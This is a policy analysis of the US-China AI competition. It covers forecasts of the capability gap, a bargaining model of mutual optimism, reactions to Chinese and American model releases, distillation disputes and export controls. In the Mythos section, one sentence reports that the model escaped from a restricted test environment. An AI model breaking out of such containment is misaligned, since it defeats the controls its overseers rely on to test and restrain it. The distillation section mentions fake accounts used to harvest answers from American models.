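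Early results will provide little evidence about which of these is right. If American progress did double in June 2026, a follower seven months behind would still be repeating the slower progress from before June until about January 2027. Until then, its scores would look the same whether or not it was later going to speed up. The gap in points could therefore widen over the winter even if the lag in months stayed the same, and only the Chinese models released in spring and summer 2027 can show whether the lag is steady or growing.

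Scores on private tests will be more informative than public rankings. On PortBench, a private test, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored 44% and 42%, while several American models scored between 60% and 80%. If Chinese scores on private tests rise while American companies are blocking distillation, Chinese companies are probably making the progress themselves. If private scores stall while public scores keep rising, Chinese companies have probably been relying on American outputs or preparing for the public tests.

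Even clear results may not settle the longer forecast. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, American officials could conclude that the controls work and that the gap will keep widening. Chinese officials could answer that the delay will end once domestic factories make enough chips. The test would be a frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips, at a scale close to what American companies use. One could appear in 2027, but its absence that year would prove little, since new chip factories take years to build.

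## What do Washington and Beijing each expect?

Mutual optimism exists only if the shares the two governments expect for themselves add up to more than the whole prize. The best evidence of this is a forecast with a number, a date or a condition attached; boasts about today's models and promises to win don't show it. Several American officials and companies have made such forecasts about the AI gap. China's leaders have mostly spoken about their country's rise in general, and some of China's best-known AI researchers doubt that it will take the lead soon.

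### An American lead of a few months

President Trump says the United States is leading China and everyone else in AI "and will continue to do so", in a statement quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

In April 2026 Bessent put the American lead at only three to six months but dismissed the suggestion that China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). He called Mythos a "step function change" and said that such jumps make it very difficult to catch up. Both claims can be true, because the same lag in months means a wider gap in capability when progress speeds up. He also cited studies projecting that the United States will have 70% or 80% of the world's computing power in a few years, and estimated that its share had already risen from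 the 30s to the 50s.

In June Bessent put more weight on the danger of losing the lead, telling the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Two days later, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks expressed concern that China was eroding the American lead, according to an article republished by Banks's office, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). At a forum in October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, estimated the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

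Bessent and Sullivan roughly agree on the size of the lead. The warnings that China could catch up are compatible with optimism, because someone who thought this would happen whatever Washington did would have little reason to campaign for policies to prevent it. The common American forecast seems to be that the United States will stay ahead if it makes the right decisions.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

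Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, sets out this conditional optimism in detail. It describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and military power.

In the first scenario, Washington has acted against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, and large-scale distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When American companies release a much more capable model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China may gain more from AI overall because it deploys its models faster in its economy and armed forces.

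The forecast is based on compute. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The paper argues that better algorithms can't make up for China's shortfall because finding them also takes compute, a reason Kaplan later gave as well.

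Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from the policies it recommends. A paper meant to persuade legislators to act also has to present the lead as something they could either secure or lose. But the forecast is specific enough to check. Part of the first scenario has already happened, with the November rule on overseas compute and the crackdown on distillation. In late November, Ahmed thought the lag could be as long as nine months, which is still below Anthropic's range.

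Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, doubts that controls can hold China back for long. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), given to a House committee in April, he supports selective controls and accepts that they have slowed Chinese AI by making compute scarce. But they have also pushed China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia supplied at least 90% of China's AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies supplied 41%. Chinese manufacturers aim to increase advanced chip production fivefold within one to two years.

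Chan's 41% and Anthropic's 4% don't conflict. Chan's figure shows who supplies the Chinese market, and Anthropic's compares Huawei's total production with Nvidia's. China could make most of its own chips and still have far fewer than the United States. The two forecasts also cover different periods. Anthropic focuses mainly on 2028, while Chan expects the controls to slow China in the near term but not stop it in the long run. Washington could rely on Anthropic's forecast and Beijing on Chan's, and both could be right.

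### What a conditional forecast does to bargaining

Mutual optimism is possible even if both governments agree about what the controls would achieve. Suppose that the United States would get 0.8 of the prize if Washington tightened and enforced them, and 0.5 if it didn't. Washington is sure that it will act, so it expects 0.8. Beijing thinks that lobbying by chip companies will probably prevent this and puts the chance of action at 20%. It therefore expects a share for itself of

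0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44

The two expected shares add up to 1.24. If the two sides would lose a combined 0.2 by racing, as in the original worked example, no deal is possible. A deal would be possible if Beijing put the chance of American action above one in three. This disagreement is about American politics, so Washington can do much to resolve it by acting.

Conditional optimism also makes allowing China to buy many more chips a major concession for Washington. If Anthropic is right, an agreement that did so would weaken the main reason to expect the American lead to grow.

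The United States also has a reason to wait before negotiating. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. It also describes a lead as necessary for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the time to offer China a deal is when it becomes clear that the United States "will decisively win". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes this passage but observes that people with such views aim for an American victory and rarely predict one with confidence, because they regard China as a serious contender.

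### Xi's "time and momentum"

Xi's remark that time and momentum are on China's side is the Chinese statement most often taken as a forecast. He made it in a speech to senior Communist Party officials on 11 January 2021, and The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported it the next day. The party journal *Qiushi* published an official English text of the speech as *Understanding the New Development Stage, Applying the New Development Philosophy* (Xi, 2021).

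The speech was about China's development as a whole and came almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. A commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, by Zhang, Han and colleagues (2021), quotes the full sentence in Chinese. Xi says that the world is going through changes unseen in a century, but that time and momentum are on China's side, and that this gives the country its composure and confidence.

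The part of the commentary printed in Zhengzhou Daily's *时与势在我们一边* (2021) ("Time and momentum are on our side") connects the phrase with technology, listing AI first among the frontier fields China should aim for. But it also quotes Xi's warning that a country that relies on others for vital supplies is like someone building a house on another person's foundations. Its optimism therefore depends on China becoming more self-reliant. Like Anthropic's forecast, this one is conditional, but it looks much further ahead.

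China's national plans set clearer goals. The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" initiative of 2025 calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Governments set such targets partly to get ministries and companies to act, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing expects. The 2025 targets are also for adoption, and China could meet them without ever having the best model.

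Official comments on the AI gap are similarly cautious about the future. In May 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called China and the United States "two leading AI powers", in a statement that Seth quotes. In October China Daily reported that China was catching up, with a wider group of Chinese developers increasingly matching DeepSeek's advances. Neither predicted that China would have the best models by a particular date.

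### Doubts among the people who build Chinese models

Some of China's leading researchers discussed that possibility in public on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), warned the audience not to read too much into the success of Chinese open models. He said that the best American models are mostly closed and that the gap "might still be widening", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* gives a milder translation, that the gap "may not have narrowed".

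The moderator then asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, answered 20% and called even that very optimistic. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. American companies could use much of it to research the next generation of models, he said, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve existing customers. He saw one possible advantage in the shortage of chips, which forces engineers to use them better.

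Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent, thought the probability was "quite high". Once someone has shown that a method works, he said, Chinese teams copy it quickly and often improve on it, as Chinese companies did with electric cars. But he said China would need to make its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and its companies would need business customers willing to pay for AI. China would also need more researchers prepared to bet on unproven ideas. When the moderator asked who was most likely to lead the next big change in methods, Yao named OpenAI.

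Yang Qiang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was also hopeful. He compared AI to the internet, which began in the United States but soon produced world-leading Chinese applications such as WeChat. He expected China to do especially well in consumer products.

Whether the bargaining theory applies depends on whether the views of China's leaders are closer to Lin's or Yao's. If we treat a country's chance of leading as a rough stand-in for its expected share, Lin's estimate gives China 0.2. The United States expects 0.8 in the worked example, so the two shares add up to exactly 1 and there is no mutual optimism. If Yao's "quite high" means about even odds, the total is 1.3 and the two sides cannot agree.

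The panel also met before the strong Chinese releases of the following summer. Lin and Tang might have given more hopeful answers in August, although in October Tang still pointed to weaknesses in chips and model design.

### Are the two governments in the same race?

Some analysts think Beijing cares less than Washington about who has the best model. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and that they are not aiming for AGI. Chinese companies therefore concentrate on making models efficient, getting people to use them, and building AI into physical products. Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The robot maker Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.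 Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI.

According to a report by JPMorganChase, the two countries hold "different theories of how AI competition is won". In its account, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a strategic advantage that nobody can challenge, while China is betting that widespread use and links to industry will matter more.

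The strong version of the American bet depends on a lead in AI becoming permanent, an idea Amodei also raised. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race that Amadori and colleagues quote, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that a permanent lead will be possible at some point. Beijing may not expect this, and if it doesn't, it has less reason to worry about being six months behind.

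Different ideas of what counts as winning can produce mutual optimism without any disagreement about the gap. Suppose both governments expect a race to give the United States 0.9 of the gains from frontier models and 0.4 of the gains from using AI across the economy. China would get the rest. If Washington thinks that the frontier makes up 80% of the prize, it expects

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8

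If Beijing thinks that use across the economy makes up 80%, it expects

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5

These are the shares in the original worked example. The two governments already agree about the gap, so measuring it better wouldn't help. But there may be more room for a bargain than in the original example, since each side could give up some of what it values less. Such a trade would be difficult because many of the chips that can train frontier models can also run the AI that factories and hospitals use.

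The contrast between the two countries is easy to exaggerate. Anthropic's paper lists domestic adoption and foreign sales among the areas of competition, although it considers model capability the most important. In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building AGI. Chan compares China's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. A chip industry built to supply factories could later supply a race for the frontier. Rendall and colleagues conclude only that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

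### What public statements reveal

Negotiators benefit from a reputation for confidence, as Yildiz points out, so an official's optimism is weak evidence of private belief. Officials may also be trying to sway other audiences. An American legislator who wants tighter controls has a reason to say that the US lead is in danger, while a Treasury secretary who wants people to invest in American AI has a reason to say that it is safe. Chinese officials have a reason to say that export controls don't work, and Anthropic suspects that those who say so are trying to influence Washington. But having a motive to make a claim doesn't make it false. Chan, who advises Congress to keep some of the controls, also thinks they will fail to stop China in the long run.

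Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more trust. At the January summit, Lin called the question about China's chances "dangerous", because speakers at such an event are not supposed to be discouraging. Tang's company had just sold shares to the public in Hong Kong, and its investors presumably wanted to hear that it was catching up. Chinese executives' complaints about a compute shortage also help American supporters of export controls, and Anthropic's paper uses such complaints as evidence that the controls work. The researchers had one motive to sound worried, because the moderator ended the panel by calling for more money and compute for Chinese AI. Even so, their doubts are probably sincere, though they are weaker evidence of what Xi and his advisers believe.

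Reports of private conversations are rare and can be hard to interpret. In May 2026, Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent was privately alarmed at how slowly the administration was making AI policy. He was worried about Washington's response to Mythos, so this doesn't contradict his public confidence about China. But it suggests he was less sure than he sounded that Washington would act in time, and the conditional American forecast depends on Washington doing so.

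Officials also know that their rivals are listening. Within a day of Bessent's June speech, the Chinese news site Guancha published *美财长大放厥词* (2026), with a headline accusing him of talking nonsense, but it still reported his claim that the United States was ahead. If an American official admitted serious doubts to an audience in New York, Beijing would hear them too.

Confident statements may therefore hide uncertainty. In July, when new Chinese models seemed to have cut the American lead from months to weeks, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on" (Chow 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). If officials on both sides privately agree with Fedasiuk, the two governments' real forecasts are closer than their speeches suggest, and a deal should be easier to reach.

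Spending and regulation are harder to fake than speeches, but they show how much each government cares about the outcome more clearly than what outcome it expects. China is paying for a nearly complete chip industry of its own, and its latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls, according to Chan. The United States has accepted lost sales to restrict Chinese access to compute. Both policies make as much sense for a government that is afraid of falling behind as for one that expects to be stronger later.

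## How did DeepSeek's models and later releases change those expectations?

Between January 2025 and July 2026, five model releases changed how people in the two countries saw the AI gap. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed Washington, Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Beijing, and DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 led to smaller arguments. Each release changed opinion about how large the gap was at the time, but opinion about where it was heading changed much less, because most of the releases were consistent with more than one theory of AI progress.

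### R1 and the $5.6 million figure

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a model it had released a month earlier. The low cost that people associated with R1 was actually the cost of V3.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows how DeepSeek reached the figure. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This total covers the final training run but not earlier research, failed experiments, the price of buying the chips, or R1's extra training.

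Within those limits, the figure is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas that link a model's size and training data to the compute it needs, and arrived at about 2.5 million chip hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after R1 came out, presumably because investors thought that AI companies would now need fewer chips.

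### Two lessons from one model

Some analysts concluded that the export controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use scarce compute more efficiently. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compared V3 with a Llama model from the American company Meta, which needed 11 times as many chip hours, on better chips, for similar or worse results. It concluded that even the most effective controls could not completely stop progress. But it also quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money.

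Amodei drew the opposite lesson, that the controls now mattered more than ever. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, and he guessed that they made training about four times cheaper each year. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before DeepSeek trained V3, so by then an equally good model should have cost a third to a quarter as much. Amodei thought V3 was enough worse than Sonnet to halve the expected cost again, so the normal trend predicted a cost about an eighth of Sonnet's. If Sonnet had cost $40 million, for example, the trend would predict $5 million, slightly less than DeepSeek's figure. He wrote that the difference this time was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

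According to reports he could not confirm, DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that this was between a third and a half of what a major American AI company had. Some were H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023 and which DeepSeek used to train V3. Others were H20s, which are weaker for training and were still legal. The reports also mentioned H100s, which the export controls had always banned, so DeepSeek could have obtained those only through smuggling. (Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied with the controls.) R1 therefore showed what very good engineers could do with chips that the United States had mostly not yet stopped them from buying.

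Amodei expected companies to spend the savings from cheaper training on better models, so their demand for chips would keep growing. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips but could hardly hide the $100 billion worth that the most powerful AI might need. Well-enforced export controls would therefore determine whether the United States was the only leading power or one of two.

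Amodei has good reason to doubt that R1 proved the controls useless, because DeepSeek had bought many of its chips before the ban. For the same reason, R1 couldn't show that the controls worked. His forecast has been partly right so far. American companies have moved far ahead in computing capacity, as he expected, but Chinese models are still only months behind.

### Mythos and the Chinese reaction

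On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company decided not to release it to the public. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes how the model found and fixed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library for handling media files. The model also escaped from a restricted test environment. Anthropic said some of these skills came from general improvements, without deliberate training.

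Bessent saw Mythos as the kind of jump that makes catching up very difficult. Officials in Beijing worried that the United States might use it as an offensive weapon, and asked why Anthropic would not let China use it even for ordinary purposes, according to InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* contrasts this private anxiety with a year in which China had promoted cheap, open AI abroad. By September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had publicly named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure, as Stan (2026) reported in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*.

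Some people who were alarmed were not pessimistic about the gap. In January, Z.ai's founder Tang Jie warned that it might still be widening. In June, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he told Elon Musk that China would match Mythos before the end of the year. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, thought that breakthroughs like Mythos could intensify competition between states, but also saw a major constructive role for China (Li 2026, *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*).

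Tang's deadline gave China less than nine months to match Mythos, which is close to the lag China was used to. Mythos may therefore have done less to change Chinese forecasts of the lag than to change Chinese views of how dangerous such a lag could be. In the bargaining model, a more dangerous lag raises the loss China expects from racing, which makes a deal easier to reach unless Mythos made Washington more optimistic by at least as much.

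### DeepSeek V4 and the shortage of chips

DeepSeek released V4 in late April 2026. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company said that the larger version, V4 Pro, beat GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4. It concluded that the model trailed the frontier by about three to six months. CAISI later put the lag at eight months.

Three fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, responded in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Chris McGuire thought the model showed that the American lead was holding and that US export controls were working. He noted that DeepSeek lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. American officials had said that the company trained it on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, and DeepSeek's report, unlike the one on V3, did not name the chips used. McGuire expected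 the United States to lead by years if loopholes in the controls were closed. Michael Horowitz thought the more important contest was over adoption, in which a cheap model that anyone can download may beat a more capable one.

Chinese commentators saw the same shortage. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates several of them, including the news site 36Kr, which reported that V4 was late partly because DeepSeek had been moving its training system from Nvidia to Huawei chips. DeepSeek had also suffered a serious training failure in mid-2025. The technology blogger Digital Life Kha'Zix admired V4's design for making the model much easier to run on Chinese chips, though he wrote that it still relied on Nvidia for training.

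DeepSeek told customers that V4 Pro's price should fall significantly once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume later in the year. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of one Ascend 950 chip in 2026, but ChinaTalk equated that to one week of American production after adjusting for quality. McGuire could cite the chip shortage as proof that the controls worked, while DeepSeek could describe it as a temporary problem that domestic chips would solve.

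### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In June 2026 security researchers said that Z.ai's new GLM-5.2 could match the latest American models, including Mythos in some cases, at finding security bugs. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* also mentions that GLM-5.2 was behind on other tasks. In CAISI's tests, it solved 39% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 66% for Mythos. The two findings are compatible, since finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack on it. Investors were still impressed by Z.ai, whose market value rose from $7 billion in January to $65 billion by mid-July.

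Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused a bigger shock on 16 July. Axios wrote the next day that America's commanding lead was gone, although Moonshot had admitted that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as Gizmodo's *China Just Dropped Another Bomb on America's Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reported. The technology investor David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed American regulation and said, "This is how you lose the AI race," according to ANI's *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026).

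A week later, tests by the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, gave a less dramatic picture. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. But K3 got much further on average than GLM-5.2, which was only a month older. An official concerned with the trend in Chinese models could find this as worrying as the headlines.

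### The argument over distillation

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia GB300 chips, which Chinese firms may not buy, and had used more of them in Thailand. He also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*. American companies had made similar charges before. Horowitz cites an allegation that Chinese distillation of Anthropic's Claude models involved more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges.

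Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, replied the next day with a joke that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Other critics said that Kratsios had shown no evidence, that distillation was common in the industry, and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports both sides.

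Xian's joke is a good reply to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable alone, but a weaker one to the claim that Fable helped. Axios dates Fable 5 to June, which would give Moonshot more time. A developer can also add another model's answers in a short stage near the end of training. For V3, DeepSeek used only 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip hours on training after the main run. Newer models need much more of this later training, but the dates alone aren't enough to tell whether Fable helped. Moonshot could also have collected answers from earlier American models.

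Chinese state media also treated the American campaign as a sign of weakness. In June 2026, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, in Science and Technology Daily, criticised Anthropic's *2028* paper for asking Washington to slow China down instead of calling for dialogue.

The dispute matters for the forecasts because distillation is a better way to catch up than to overtake. A company that trains mainly on answers from American models needs an American model that is already ahead. It may outperform any one of these teacher models by combining several. DeepSeek combined its own models in this way when it trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into V4. But a company has to find its own methods for the hardest problems, which no teacher model can answer well.

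K3's strong test scores were consistent with both Kratsios's account and Moonshot's. If Kratsios was right, K3 showed how much China could gain from American models and chips, and Washington could hope to cut off both. Moonshot's account implied that Chinese engineers could reach the frontier by themselves and might one day pass it.

### Why a strong model may change nobody's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, explains how a dramatic event can leave a disagreement untouched. Suppose there are two theories of how Chinese companies build strong models. One is that efficiency beats controls, so engineers can go on making up for a lack of chips. The other is that stockpiled chips are running out, so Chinese progress will soon slow down. For any event,

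odds after the event = odds before × (probability of the event under one theory / its probability under the other)

Suppose Washington puts 80% on the theory that the chips are running out, and Beijing puts 80% on the efficiency theory. Both theories give a strong new Chinese model this year a probability of 0.6. When the model appears, each side multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.6, which is 1, so its odds stay the same. This would be true even if the model surprised everyone, because if both theories had given it a probability of 0.05, the ratio would still be 1.

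The event can still change other beliefs. Suppose Washington had also put some weight on a third theory, that the controls had already stopped China. Under that theory, a strong model would have had a probability of only 0.1. Washington would now largely abandon it, but would still consider a shortage of chips four times as likely as lasting efficiency. R1 seems to have had a similar effect, making it hard to believe that China could not build a good reasoning model while leaving open what would happen next.

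A long delay in a major Chinese release would be more useful evidence. Suppose such a delay has a probability of 0.7 if the chips are running out and 0.3 if efficiency beats controls. The table shows the probability each government would assign to the chips running out after seeing the delay.

| | Washington | Beijing | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 60 |
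| After a strong model | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| After one long delay | 90% | 37% | 53 |
| After a second, independent delay | 96% | 58% | 38 |

Even good evidence changes the two governments' expectations slowly. They are still far apart after one delay, and it takes a second delay for Beijing to think the chips are more likely than not to be running out. A government waiting for evidence to persuade its rival would need several such events, all in its favor.

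The example also assumes that both sides fix their probabilities in advance. In practice, people often work out what their theory predicted after seeing the result. American officials attributed K3 to smuggled chips and distillation. If they would explain any strong Chinese model the same way, no model could count against their theory.

### The evidence that did tell the theories apart

Mythos was some evidence against the view that Chinese models were about to catch up, since such a large jump was less likely if American progress was running out. It was weak evidence on whether China could repeat the jump a few months later. DeepSeek's trouble in serving V4 Pro was better evidence that the controls were hurting, because a company with enough chips would not turn customers away. But it only reflected the chip supply in spring 2026, and by December DeepSeek was running much of the traffic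 for a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, on the Huawei chips it had been waiting for.

GLM-5.2 and K3 were evidence against the prediction that the controls would produce a growing lag by the summer of 2026. They were weaker evidence against the views of Amodei and McGuire, who had predicted a long lead only if Washington closed the loopholes.

New safeguards that American companies introduced to make distillation harder helped to delay GLM-5.5, according to a person cited by The Business Times. This is the most informative evidence so far, because the safeguards should have made no difference if Chinese progress were entirely home-grown. The trouble probably began before the November rule on overseas computing took effect, since the model was due that month.

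The delay is still only weak evidence. The report of it relies on anonymous sources, and GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, so ordinary technical problems could also have delayed it. V4 was also months late, for reasons that had more to do with Huawei's chips. Long delays are therefore fairly common under either theory, and the true ratio may be smaller than the one in the example. Moonshot's fear that the time between its releases could double is a forecast, and its releases over the coming year will show whether it was right.

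### What the governments did next

Alarm over DeepSeek did not consistently lead to tighter American policy. In January 2025, Amodei wanted to ban even the H20 chip, but by late 2026 Washington was licensing sales of the more powerful H200. After V4's release, a panel of American agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist. The administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

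Moonshot's Kimi K3 had more effect, starting a debate about banning Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Nvidia's chief executive argued for embracing them instead. Bessent threatened sanctions on companies that stole American technology, and China's Commerce Ministry promised "all necessary measures" in reply. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, warned that the dispute could damage US–China cooperation on AI.

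The November rule targeted the kind of access Kratsios had described. Data centres abroad now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to five more countries, including Thailand and Malaysia, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out these terms. K3 was probably not the only cause, because officials had worried about the loophole for months. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead.

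Chinese policy changed in smaller ways. In July regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, and Xi called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI risks, according to ChinaTalk. In the weeks before the September summit, Beijing prepared sanctions against American AI companies that it would use only if Washington acted first. It still wanted a "mutually beneficial" approach to the AI talks, according to InternetUA.

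None of this shows that either government changed its forecast to match the other's. K3 may even have strengthened American optimism in the end, because the American forecast of a growing lead depended on Washington closing the loopholes, and the shock of a strong Chinese model gave Washington a reason to close one.

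## What terms has each side put forward, and what has been agreed?

Neither government has published an offer for a settlement over AI, but their plans, speeches and official accounts of meetings show roughly what each would ask for. Washington wants to stay ahead, keep its export controls, and discuss shared dangers. Beijing wants equal standing, an end to restrictions on technology, and rules written in international bodies that every country can join. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, but nothing they agreed on AI required either government to give up any of these aims.

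### Washington's terms

The Trump administration set out its position in *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. The plan treats AI as a race the United States has to win. It recommends stricter enforcement of the chip controls, new controls on components of chip-making machines, and pressure on allies to adopt matching rules. American companies would sell complete AI systems to friendly countries, and American diplomats would resist Chinese influence in the bodies that set international standards. The plan does not recommend an agreement with Beijing.

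By May 2026 the administration was ready to talk. During the Beijing summit that month, Bessent said that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" about AI with China "because we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He doubted they would happen if China were the one that far ahead. On that reasoning, Washington could hardly give up its lead in the talks. Trump similarly said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

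The administration also limits what the talks can lead to. After the September summit, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) quotes him and adds that the United States has asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

These terms make the most sense if the American lead will last as long as Washington protects it. Chhabra (2025), of Anthropic, told a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Officials who thought China would catch up regardless would see the export controls as losing value every year, and would do better to trade them for Chinese concessions while Beijing still cared about the controls. Washington has licensed sales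 of the H200 chip, but there is no public sign that it asked for limits on Chinese AI in return.

If Beijing expects the gap to close, it has good reason to refuse a settlement based on the American forecast. In the worked example, that settlement would give China 0.2 of the prize, but China expects racing to be worth 0.4 after costs. Even if the settlement removed all danger of catastrophe, Beijing would accept 0.2 only if it put the risk from racing at 40% or more. Bessent's argument also gives Beijing a reason to wait, because if talks depend on who is ahead, a country that expects to draw level can expect better terms later.

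### Beijing's terms

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. The Chinese plan gives the United Nations a central role and promises to help developing countries. The same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies.

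Xi asked for something similar between the two countries when he met Trump on 24 September 2026. He said both had "strong AI capabilities" and should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Export controls are the most obvious way the United States guards against China, though the passage doesn't mention chips. China has criticised the controls for holding back its companies, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports.

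Since May, Xi and Trump have both used the phrase "strategic stability" for the relationship they want, but they seem to mean different things by it. Xi means a predictable relationship in which Washington doesn't impede China's economic and geopolitical rise, according to an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Trump is more interested in opening the Chinese market to American business. The export controls are compatible with Trump's version but not with Xi's.

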